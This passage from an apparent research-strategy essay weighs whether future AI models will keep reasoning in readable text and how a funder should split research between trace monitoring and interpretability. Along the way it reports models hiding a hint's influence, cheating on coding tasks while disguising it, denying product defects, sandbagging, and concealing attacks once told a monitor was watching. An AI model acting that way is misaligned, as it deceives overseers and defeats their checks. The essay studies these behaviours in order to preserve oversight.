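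The experts the institute interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace reasoning in text. Current systems also store memories and exchange messages in text, but the report said later ones might use vectors for both. An agent could then write out its reasoning on each task and still carry information between tasks, or to other agents, in a form nobody can read.

Other laboratories face the same pressures. Mowshowitz writes that before Astra, Anthropic's Claude models had much more control over their traces than OpenAI's models did, and he suggests that Anthropic's accidental training on traces may be the reason. Astra now has a similar degree of control. According to draganover, both companies have published perplexity scores and are discussing ways to move beyond trace monitoring. Google DeepMind's interpretability team already expects developers to shift towards reasoning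 in vectors.

The developers' joint position is more protective of readable text but allows exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to monitor AI reasoning this way. It also accepts that other considerations may override its advice. For example, future research might show that grading a model's reasoning steps makes the model safer overall, even if it becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI has said it will not accept a decline in monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't published the limit. None of these positions would prevent a competitor from adopting a much deeper design if it proved cheaper or more capable.

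### Odds for the three trajectories

This evidence supports rough odds of 20% that the most capable models of 2027 and 2028 will follow the legible trajectory, 65% that they will follow the mixed one and 15% that they will follow the latent one. These are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably differ by 10 points or more on any of them.

The mixed trajectory is the most likely because it already describes Astra fairly well. Astra's traces reveal long reasoning, but a harmless-looking trace is weaker evidence than it was a year earlier. To return to the legible trajectory, developers would have to reverse the rise in controllability and keep no-CoT capability from growing faster than the difficulty of dangerous tasks. Reversing the rise in controllability may be possible if indirect training pressure is an important cause of it. Limiting no-CoT capability is harder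 because ordinary progress in pretraining increases it.

The latent trajectory probably requires a new design, such as one with many more loops or one that feeds vectors back for hundreds of steps. Nobody has publicly shown that this works at the scale of a leading model, and OpenAI's researchers say they want to avoid it. But two years is enough time for several generations of models, and one competitor's success could change everyone's incentives. Most of the 15% probability therefore falls in 2028.

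We can add the mixed trajectory to the invented example with 100 researchers by assuming that each kind of work is then worth the average of its legible and latent values. The table compares these odds with a more optimistic set and a more pessimistic one.

| Odds | Legible | Mixed | Latent | Best split, traces / internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 40% | 50% | 10% | 61 / 39 |
| Central | 20% | 65% | 15% | 46 / 54 |
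| Worried | 10% | 60% | 30% | 32 / 68 |

Under the central odds, a funder who kept the original 55 to 45 split would lose about 0.1 points out of almost 27. The evidence from 2026 is a reason for funders who concentrate heavily on traces to do so less, but it hardly matters to a funder whose researchers are already divided about evenly between traces and internals.

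## Cheap experiments that would show where reasoning is heading

Better evidence could still substantially change the odds of 20% for legible reasoning, 65% for mixed and 15% for latent. An experiment is worth running for this purpose if it takes much less effort than it could redirect, produces results before the funder commits its researchers, and could have a result that would change the split.

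Few experiments are cheap enough to be worth running. In the invented example with 100 researchers, knowing the trajectory for certain is worth 1.5 points under these odds, down from 4.2 when the only possibilities were legible and latent. The value is lower because the mixed trajectory is likely, and the best split for it (43 to 57) is close to the 46 to 54 split the funder would choose anyway.

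Suppose a test reports either "legible" or "latent", is right 80% of the time in those two trajectories, and gives each report half the time in the mixed one. That test is worth about 0.2 points, or roughly three of the funder's 200 person-years. A test that is right two times in three is worth about one person-year. Both figures assume that the result arrives immediately and that every researcher can change projects, so a real test would be worth less.

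### No-CoT time horizons

A no-CoT time horizon describes what a model can do without writing any reasoning, measured by how long people need for the same tasks. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, introduced a set of benchmarks for this, covering subjects such as arithmetic, chess puzzles and the detection of sabotage. Each problem has an estimated human solving time. The model has to answer without reasoning first, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures after correcting for lucky guesses. The curve has the form

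p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human solving time, h is the time at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls. With h at 3 minutes and k at 1, a model would solve 75% of one-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute ones.

The follow-up post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that the method gave GPT-5.5 a time horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. Rohan Subramani notes in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought* (2026) that horizons had been doubling about once a year.

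The method couldn't give a reliable estimate for Astra, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks to show where the model would start to fail. The curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 150 minutes, but it was so flat (k was about 0.28) that it also implied a 33% success rate on tasks that take people 32 hours. To get a more believable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks on which scores hardly varied gave 9 minutes.

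A reader of the post objected that Astra might well solve half of any new two-to-four-hour tasks, and preferred to say only that its horizon is probably above 8 minutes. That conclusion is safer because the upper limit comes largely from the assumed failures. The comparison with GPT-5.5 on individual benchmarks doesn't depend on those assumed failures. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 39% to 77%.

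OpenAI reports that UK AISI measured about 31 minutes for Astra, on mathematics alone, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling a year, a gain of that size would take about three years, though some of the gain may come from problems Astra had already seen in training.

Subramani suspected the same thing and wrote new questions to check. The test used 24 prompts and collected 540 answers from each model, so one person can repeat it in a few days. To answer one question, the model had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30% of the time. In the other versions of the question, the model had to work out the city first.

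| How the question identified Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps without writing, compared with two or three for Sol. Contamination therefore can't explain the whole gain. But a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer even the questions Astra failed, so a 30-minute horizon in mathematics is a poor guide to other kinds of reasoning. The method's main flaw is that it reduces large differences between tasks to a single number, and a harmful plan may resemble the tasks Astra finds hard. The horizon also measures what a model could leave unwritten, which may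 be more than it actually leaves out.

### Looped and ordinary models compared

To find out whether architecture makes reasoning harder to monitor, researchers can train small models that differ only in their architecture. A useful set would have four models trained on the same data, including the same later training in reasoning:

- an ordinary model with 12 layers
- an ordinary model with 24 layers
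- a model that runs its 12 layers twice
- a model that runs its 12 layers eight times

If the model that loops twice is harder to monitor than both ordinary ones, looping itself makes monitoring harder. If only the last model is harder to monitor, depth is probably the cause.

As a rough estimate, suppose the 12-layer model has a billion parameters and each model trains on 100 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token for each pass through the layers. At 400 trillion operations a second, the four runs would take about 5,400 hours on one AI chip. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $16,000, less than several months of a researcher's time.

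In the largest comparison so far, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested two existing models, ByteDance's Ouro models, whose users can change the number of loops. The larger one has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for a depth of 192. The researchers gave the models questions with a hint. In five of the eight tasks, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. They ran each model with four, six and eight loops and had another model judge whether the trace revealed that the hint had influenced the answer.

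The score adjusts for questions the model would have solved without the hint. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. The hint then accounts for at least half of the correct answers. If the monitor flags 30% of the correct answers, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The score is capped at 100% and false alarms don't lower it, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 100%.

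Extra loops made some traces less revealing when the researchers told the models to conceal the hint. Between four and eight loops, the smaller model's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Changes in the length of the traces or the models' accuracy didn't explain the results. In one logic puzzle, the trace referred to the user's guess 22 times at four loops, six times at six loops and never at eight, though the final answer was the same.

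A second comparison pointed the other way. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, averaged 78.8% under the same instruction to conceal, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. These models also differed in training data and general ability, so the comparison with Ouro is better controlled. But the Ouro test used eight loops, twice the model's default, and a model trained with eight loops from the start might write differently.

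Wang and colleagues cite an 18 September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover that examines the question through post-training, the stage after basic language training. According to its title, deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable than normal ones "in a setting". The two studies suggest that extra depth can help a model conceal an influence when it has an incentive to, but they give much less support to the idea that every looped model is hard to monitor.

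### OpenAI's released evaluations on open-weight models

In April 2026 OpenAI published most of the datasets from its monitorability tests, along with the scoring code. It left out some tests that rely on private or restricted data (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Anyone can now run the rest on successive models from one open-weight family, whose full traces are available. The comparison should use the same monitor throughout and traces of similar length.

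The computing is affordable, at about $900 per model. This estimate assumes 500 questions, each run 30 times with a hint and 30 times without, at 5,000 tokens a run. The model would write 150 million tokens and the monitor would read them, each at an assumed $3 per million tokens. So far, OpenAI's published scores are mostly for its own models. Its original study also covered two open-weight models, but they came from different families, so their scores can't show a trend.

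Chance can create a false trend. A test based on hints can use a question only if the hint changes the model's behaviour, but random variation will make a hint with no effect appear to have one about half the time. Chance has already produced one false trend. OpenAI had reported that monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) fell late in a large training run, but the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, and the test was scoring ordinary mistakes.

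Guan and colleagues now split each question's runs at random. They use 60% of them to decide whether the hint had a clear effect and calculate the score from the other 40%, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the score. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass, they report no score. Under this rule, they could no longer report a score for the late part of the training run. The drawback is that many questions drop out. If a model chooses an answer about half the time, the hint has to change that rate by roughly 33 percentage points for the question to count.

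This problem is worse when comparisons use fewer runs. Wang and colleagues ran each question four times. If a hint had no effect and the model was right half the time, it would still, by chance, give more correct answers in four runs with the hint than in four without it in 36% of cases. In the Ouro tests, they reduced the risk by keeping only questions on which the hint seemed to help at all three loop depths.

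The released tests mostly measure what a model writes when it has no special reason to hide anything, which is their main flaw. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack at first. When the researchers added a sentence telling Astra that such a monitor was watching, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. Researchers would learn much more about future models by running the released tests both with and without a sentence like this, which would take roughly twice the compute.

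Models might also influence the score. When researchers asked Astra to be less monitorable on a coding test, its cheating became harder to detect, but it couldn't make itself easier to monitor when asked.

### Loops against written steps at equal compute

Geiping and colleagues designed Huginn to use extra computation to repeat some of its layers, where other models use it to write more reasoning steps. If these loops improve accuracy as much as written steps do for the same computation, developers have a strong reason to move reasoning out of the text and into the model's internals. Researchers can test this by fixing the number of layer-steps (the number of tokens times the number of layers each token passes through) and comparing accuracy when the model uses them for loops or for written steps. They can then repeat the test with more layer-steps, mainly to see whether accuracy keeps rising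 with more loops. With an open model, this requires no training, and a small team could finish it in weeks.

Early results favour written reasoning by a wide margin. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without written reasoning, increasing the number of loops from 4 to 32 raised the model's accuracy only from 3.11% to 4.93%, and further loops didn't help. When Huginn could write out its steps, it scored at least 24.87%, according to a summary of the paper.

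The two approaches didn't get equal compute, however. Suppose a written solution takes 150 tokens and the answer three more. At 32 loops, each token passes through 132 layers, so the total is about 20,000 layer-steps. Huginn would need almost 1,700 loops per token to use as much compute on the three answer tokens alone. Its developers trained it with up to 32 loops and ran it with up to 64, which makes it the deepest looped transformer in the academic literature, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. A fair test at this scale would therefore need short written solutions or models built for far more loops.

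Outsiders can run a rougher version on commercial models by adding filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, to the end of a question. This gives the model more tokens to compute on without letting it write down its reasoning. The follow-up to *Think Fast* found that 500 filler tokens raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 points, and that 1,000 did no better. Because the model reads all the filler in parallel, the filler adds almost no serial depth, so the test may understate what loops could do.

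The main flaw is Huginn's limited ability. It never had the reinforcement learning that taught leading models to reason at length, so its curve may be flat only because nobody trained it to use its loops well.

### Asking developers for computational depth

Asking a developer how deep its model is costs almost nothing, and the developer can work out the answer before training begins. Redwood Research measures opaque serial depth by counting simple operations on pairs of numbers along the longest path that doesn't pass through ordinary text. For a standard transformer this is roughly

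depth = L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the activation vector, n is the number of tokens the model can read at once, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600.

Running all the model's layers twice would double its depth from 8,600 to 17,200, slightly more than that of the deepest open-weight reasoning model Redwood Research found. Feeding vectors back for 1,000 steps would instead raise it to 8.6 million. If a developer adopted fully latent reasoning, the depth it reported would almost certainly rise sharply.

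No leading developer has published a verified figure. The closest thing to one is Pachocki's factor-of-two comparison with GPT-4, from which *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research suggests that outsiders could verify such reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the design.

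Developers should report depth for a complete run, because depth per token can be misleading. As a model writes, it caches some activations from each token for use in computing later ones. In an ordinary transformer, the cache can't carry information from late layers back to early ones. But some looped designs may save memory by caching only the last loop's results. The first loop on the next token could then read those results, so hidden reasoning could continue from token to token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that in such a model, a limit on loops per token might not limit hidden depth over a whole response. At 200 layers per token, a 1,000-token response could contain a chain of up to 200,000 layers.

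Even a correct figure is an imperfect guide to monitorability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high score comes from long chains of very light computation, which Redwood Research considers a fault in its own definition. Subramani suspects the opposite error for looped models. Each loop gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in its early layers, so doubling the depth this way may help hidden reasoning more than the figure indicates.

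### What each result would justify

The moves in the last column are relative to a starting split of 46 people on traces and 54 on internals. A test that is right two-thirds of the time justifies moving 7 people, and one that is right 80% of the time justifies moving 12. Assigning each experiment to an accuracy group is a judgement.

| Experiment | Result if legible | Result if mixed | Result if latent | Move in effort |
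|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT horizons on new questions | Stay at a few minutes | Reach tens of minutes but grow no faster than the tasks models can do with writing | Reach hours and grow faster than those tasks | 7 to traces or 7 to internals |
| Matched looped and ordinary models | Equally easy to monitor at every depth | Deeper models hide more only when told to | Deeper models hide more without instructions | 7 to traces or 7 to internals |
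| Released evaluations, with and without a warning about monitoring | Scores stay high both times | Scores fall only after the warning | Scores fall both times | 12 to traces or 12 to internals |
| Loops against written steps | Loops stop helping early | Loops replace short written solutions | Loops keep up with long ones | 7 to traces or 7 to internals |
| Verified depth for a complete run | Unchanged | Up to a few times higher | At least ten times higher | 7 to traces or 35 to internals |

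The figure of 35 assumes that a tenfold rise in a leading model's depth is ten times as likely in the latent trajectory as in the mixed one, and 30 times as likely as in the legible one. The best split between traces and internals would then be 11 to 89. Some of the people working on internals should first check whether their tools work on the new design.

Results that match the mixed column change very little, since even proof of the mixed trajectory would move only three people. A funder also shouldn't simply add the moves together, because a longer horizon and worse scores on the released evaluations may both result from a more capable model.

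Given the effort each experiment takes, the released evaluations and the no-CoT tests on new questions should come first. Both can be run within days of a model's release and take a small fraction of a person-year. Matched training is harder to justify as a forecast alone, because it would take most of the person-year that a test of its accuracy is worth. It may still be worth funding for what it would teach developers about design.

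### Do small models predict large ones?

One result from a small model has already failed to hold in a larger one. Reinforcement learning reduced the small OLMo-3 model's control over its reasoning trace but increased Astra's, although the difference may come as much from the tasks each model was trained on as from size.

Small models may also be too weak for the test. Wang and colleagues tried Huginn, but it rarely used the hints and didn't reliably follow instructions to conceal them. They left out agent and coding tasks, where monitoring matters most, because those tasks would be too hard for existing open looped models.

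A probe can also score perfectly on a simple task without tracking the model's reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Maryam Fatima trained a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters on a task in which the input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 at every loop depth, but so did probes on the model before this training and on the raw input. The probes had detected that the leak was present, so their scores are not evidence that they could follow what the model did with it in its latent reasoning.

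Small experiments are better for testing explanations than for predicting numbers. *Testing which LLM architectures can do hidden serial reasoning* compared a four-layer transformer with a four-layer Mamba, a design that passes information along the sequence in a recurrent state. Its author expected Mamba to do better at hidden reasoning, but the transformer did. Mamba's recurrence turned out to be less expressive than the author assumed, so one can't infer much about a design just from its being called "recurrent".

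For forecasting, the trend in an effect across several model sizes is more useful than the result at one size. If the gap between looped and ordinary models grows from 300 million parameters to one billion and again to three billion, a funder has some reason to expect a gap in larger models. If the gap shrinks as size increases, even a large gap in the smallest pair is weak evidence that larger models will differ.

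### When a design changes without notice

A trend describes the designs that developers have already used. A horizon of three minutes in June 2026, doubling every year, would reach about 3.6 minutes by September. The low end of the follow-up's range for Astra is 8 minutes, more than twice that. Whatever caused the jump, it shows that one release can quickly overtake a forecast.

More data on existing models can't remove this risk. If there is a 5% chance in each half-year that a leading developer releases a model that does most of its reasoning in activations, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Only information from inside the companies would change that estimate before such a release, which is why Redwood Research wants depth reports to cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

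Without such reports, outsiders can still prepare to respond faster to a release. They can write new multi-step questions and keep them unpublished, choose a fixed monitor, and record earlier models' scores before the next model appears. A funder can also decide beforehand how many people to move in response to each possible result, so that a surprising score doesn't lead to months of argument about what it means.

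## Can safety research keep reasoning readable?

So far the funder has treated the odds of legible, mixed and latent reasoning as fixed and chosen the best split for those odds. But some research could make legible reasoning more likely, for example by finding a training method that keeps traces informative or by producing test results that lead a company to drop an opaque design.

### What a change in the odds is worth

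Work on keeping reasoning readable, or legibility work, has two sources of value:

value = direct value + Δp × (V_legible − V_latent)

The direct value is what the work contributes if the trajectory stays the same, such as a better test for monitors. Δp is how much the work raises the chance of the legible future, and each V is one future's total value to the funder.

In the invented example with 100 researchers, V included only research output. A legible future could also have extra value, D, because developers would stop more misbehaviour, investigators could find out why an incident happened, and governments would see evidence of problems earlier.

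Suppose the funder moves 10 of the 100 people to legibility work with no direct value. The other 90 produce 25.5 points instead of 26.9, a loss of about 1.4. The output of those 90 is worth 27.5 points in the legible future and 22.6 in the latent one, a difference of 4.9. If the ten people raise the chance of the legible future by 2 percentage points, they add 0.02 × (4.9 + D) points, which makes up for the loss only if D is at least 64.

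| Rise in the chance of the legible future | D needed if the work has no direct value | D needed if half of it also counts as trace research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 133 | 63 |
| 2 points | 64 | 29 |
| 5 points | 23 | 9 |
| 10 points | 9 | 2 |

A D of 64 is more than twice what all 100 researchers would produce. A funder who thinks readable reasoning could prevent a catastrophe may well value it that highly, but the move makes little sense for a funder who cares only about research output. Partial success is also worth less. If a mixed future is halfway in value between the other two, research that keeps it from becoming latent is worth half as much for each point of probability.

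### Keeping graders away from traces

The simplest way to protect traces is to leave them out of the reward. If training punishes a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop writing about it but keep cheating. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers, other things being equal, not to train traces to "look nice". It also declines to recommend that companies publish raw traces, because public scrutiny could create pressure to clean them up.

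The rule against grading reasoning traces is difficult to follow even for companies that want to, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken it by accident. Large training runs use many kinds of task, each with its own grading code. If a run has 500 graders and each has a 0.2% chance of including the trace by mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Software that removes the trace before any grader receives the output would be safer than relying on engineers to check every grader.

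### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Traces can become misleading even when nobody grades them. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, by Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and colleagues, found this in two of three tests with small models and proposed a reward to prevent it. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are a model's trace and its final output. For a single run, the researchers estimate

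I = ln [P(output | trace, question) / average P(output | trace′, question)]

where the average covers all 16 traces the model wrote for the same question.

Suppose a model would answer "8" with probability 0.9 after the trace it wrote, but with an average probability of 0.3 across the 16 traces. The estimate is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the answer is equally likely after every trace, the estimate is zero, because the trace carries no information about the answer. The calculation needs no labels, and a common method of reinforcement learning already generates several attempts at each question.

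One test used difficult mathematics problems, with a checker that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The researchers also rewarded the model when a monitor reading its trace judged the work honest. On a problem about melting snowballs, whose correct answer was 1/5, the model wrote plausible steps leading to 1/2 and then answered −50, which fooled the monitor. A model that also received the mutual-information reward answered 1/2, which was wrong but followed from its trace.

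Rewarding models for satisfying the monitor made their traces more misleading in all three tests. With the new reward, cheating disappeared during training in a coding test and never took hold in mathematics. In the third test, which involved translating theorems into a formal language, cheating became less common but persisted.

### Repairing three damaged models

The researchers then tried to repair models whose traces were already uninformative. They rewarded mutual information and subtracted a penalty, weighted by β, for changing the model's answers.

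The first model was GPT-OSS 120B, which they had trained to reason more briefly. That training had cut its median trace from 886 tokens to 256 without reducing its accuracy on science questions. But the traces left out more of the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and a score that combined readability with completeness fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The repair raised the score to 0.90 and lengthened the median trace to 598 tokens.

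The second was a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it. After the repair, the monitor's accuracy was about 79%, the same as before the model learned to cheat.

The third model, also based on GPT-OSS 120B, answered customers' questions for a fictional company. It had learned from documents that the company concealed product defects and that a monitor looked for reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained a disguised trace, yet the model began to disguise its own traces. It denied defects in 76% of cases, and the monitor was 73% accurate. After the repair, the model disclosed the defect every time and the monitor's accuracy reached 100%.

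The 100% score doesn't show whether a model that kept lying would have become easier to catch. This model had stopped lying, so a monitor that called every response honest would have scored the same. The coding model also cheated less after the repair. Making models more honest is valuable, but a developer needs monitoring most when that effort fails.

Another experiment had the same problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with the new reward on scenarios containing clues that they were tests, and on realistic versions of the same scenarios. The share of traces that mentioned being tested rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with the largest penalty but fell to 7.2% with the smallest. In both cases the model also carried out far fewer harmful requests. The researchers leave open whether the training revealed existing suspicions or changed the model's behaviour more broadly.

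The method can also reward a trace that doesn't help a monitor. For example, a trace could predict every function name in a program without revealing that the program cheats. The researchers prove that a trace must carry some information about the output to help a monitor, but that this isn't enough. The method is promising enough to test on larger models, especially ones that still misbehave after the training.

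### Teaching models to admit shortcuts

A more direct approach is to teach a model what to disclose. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to acknowledge when a hint had influenced its answer. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. Afterward, 6% of its responses were undetected reward hacks, compared with 88% for a model given only the reinforcement learning.

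The model reported the influence of hints in 8% of cases at the start, 42% after the first stage and 94% after reinforcement learning. This result is more relevant to monitoring than the customer-service one because the model still had an incentive to cheat and its traces showed when it did. But the researchers knew which kind of shortcut to train it to report. A model might not report a kind of cheating that its developers hadn't thought of.

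### Does ordinary reinforcement learning help?

Reasoning traces sometimes become more revealing even when training doesn't reward this. Xiong and colleagues measured the effect in two small models using the product of sensitivity and specificity, a score OpenAI also reports. Averaged over the models, training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following raised the score by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. Training on mathematics alone raised it by 0.11 at first, but the score stayed below that peak in the later steps.

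Adding a final stage of instruction-following training helped most. Qwen3-4B's best average score was 0.64 with this stage, compared with 0.54 for training on the other subjects alone. Developers could try this with little extra work, since they already train models to follow instructions.

However, the gains seemed to come mainly from more predictable responses and closer attention to the question, rather than from answers depending more on the written reasoning. Training a model to follow instructions may also give it more control over what it writes, which would make deliberate concealment easier. Developers should therefore measure both effects in the same experiment.

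Outsiders can study the published details of open-weight models to find other training practices that help or harm readability. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* reviews these details for clues about how leading companies train their models, and describes today's mostly readable reasoning as a "happy accident".

### The monitorability tax

A developer can also keep reasoning readable by using a smaller model that thinks for longer. OpenAI pretrained models with amounts of compute that differed by up to a factor of 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. Researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models with the same average score on three capability tests.

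Matching a larger model this way takes extra computing power. Using that power to let the larger model think for longer would give slightly better performance but lower monitorability. OpenAI counts this loss of performance as part of the monitorability tax and describes it as small.

For example, suppose a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while one that uses 50 billion needs 6,000. The smaller model needs 1.5 times as much computation. It may also take longer to answer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

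The repair of GPT-OSS 120B provides another estimate. Raising the score from 0.80 to 0.86 made the median trace a third longer, and raising it to 0.90 made the trace 2.3 times as long as the compressed version. For a company that spends $1 billion a year generating reasoning, a third more tokens would cost about $330 million. No funder of safety research could pay that for a developer, but researchers might find a way to get the same improvement with 10% more tokens. Reducing the number of extra tokens could therefore do more to keep reasoning readable than persuading companies to pay for them.

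In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia propose training a model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict. This would leave less room for hidden reasoning, so they expect the model to write out more of its reasoning. The idea is attractive because it might reduce the computation needed for each token, though longer traces could offset the reduction. The model could still use all its layers on difficult tokens, where hidden reasoning may matter most.

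### Promises between competitors

OpenAI has promised to respect a limit on further declines in monitorability but hasn't published that limit, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise. A checkable promise might require monitors to catch at least 90% of sabotage on a fixed set of tests and wrongly flag at most 1% of honest runs.

The Frontier Model Forum gives more specific advice about design. It suggests that a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable. But the advice is voluntary and allows exceptions.

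After the reports about Astra, several OpenAI researchers called for a shared commitment. Korbak wanted leading companies to agree never to train a large recurrent model or any other model that can't be monitored. Pachocki has proposed turning company policies into mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

Whether a voluntary agreement would hold depends on how much a company gains by breaking it. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 if both keep reasoning readable. If one switches to an opaque design alone, it gains 2 and its rival loses 2. If both switch, neither gains anything. Each company should keep reasoning readable only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. Reliable reports about each other's models could give them that confidence. But if a company gained 4 by switching alone, each would do better by switching,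 whatever its rival did, and an agreement would need penalties to hold.

The White House Accord could provide some outside checking. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments by six American AI companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The reported milestones don't mention readable reasoning. An auditor could raise the subject, but would need access to the reasoning traces to check a company's claims about them.

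### Disclosure and liability

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to report five things with each major model:

- whether qualified outsiders can inspect its raw traces and relevant details of its architecture
- how easily people can read its reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how well its traces reflect the computation behind its answers, using several kinds of test
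- what share of harmful behaviour escapes the monitoring system
- how much monitors improve when they can read the trace as well as the actions

The researchers chose these five from 21 candidates, which they scored for informativeness and feasibility. They then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish. Each of the five has been reported by at least one of these companies, but none of the companies reports all five.

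They don't specify which tests companies should use, so that companies can adopt better methods and have less opportunity to game a fixed test. But this makes it harder to compare companies, which a worried competitor needs to do. A reasonable compromise would be to add a small set of common tests and keep some of the questions secret.

Davies and Bearman acknowledge that disclosure may not be enough. OpenAI reported Astra's decline, received a lot of criticism and released the model anyway.

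Liability could make an opaque design more expensive. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI whose reasoning nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They point to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department. Courts often have to decide what someone knew or intended. After such an incident, the trace may be the best evidence of why an agent acted.

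Suppose an opaque design saves a company $50 million a year, but a court could award an extra $500 million in damages after a serious incident that left no readable record. If the chance of such an incident is 5% a year, the expected penalty is $25 million a year and the company still saves money overall. If the chance is 15%, the expected penalty rises to $75 million, which exceeds the savings. A rule like this would affect design only if companies expected courts to apply it, so it would be a slow way to influence models built in 2027 and 2028.

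### The case that this work will fail

Economic pressure is one reason to doubt that safety research can keep reasoning readable. The compressed version of GPT-OSS 120B used about 70% fewer tokens at the median without losing accuracy. Companies will want savings like that even if they never adopt a looped design, and customers won't notice what is missing from a trace they can't read. Any company that accepts a monitorability tax gives its competitors an advantage.

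Better pretraining is even harder to resist, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. Training can encourage a model to write more than the task requires, but this doesn't prevent the model from concealing something by leaving it out.

Training models to write readable traces could also make monitoring worse. In Anwar and colleagues' own experiments, some models learned to write convincing steps towards one answer and then give another. Their method avoids rewarding a trace for sounding honest, but a model might still learn to include harmless details that predict its output while omitting its motive. Developers might then trust the trace more than they should.

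The funder can include this risk in the calculation. Suppose D is 64 if the traces in a legible future are honest and −30 if they only look honest, and there is a one in five chance that they only look honest. The average D is then about 45, and the ten researchers have to raise the chance of the legible future by 2.8 percentage points instead of 2 to break even.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks strategies that depend on readable traces are certain to fail eventually, and that coordinating everyone around such a fragile technique is a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is a poor reason to break a useful method early, with nothing to replace it. Shavit has the better argument for the next two years, but Achiam's is a good reason not to let work on readable traces crowd out research on internals.

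The sceptics are probably right that training alone can't keep reasoning readable for long. Their claim that models must gain more control over their traces as they become more capable is less certain. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon controls its traces no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro does, after accounting for trace length. This is the company's own assessment of one model, but it suggests that training choices still make a difference.

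### Has safety research changed a design decision?

Safety research has influenced what companies measure. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first model with a published controllability score, from a test suite OpenAI built with university researchers. Later system cards included similar scores, so outsiders could see that they rose sharply with Astra.

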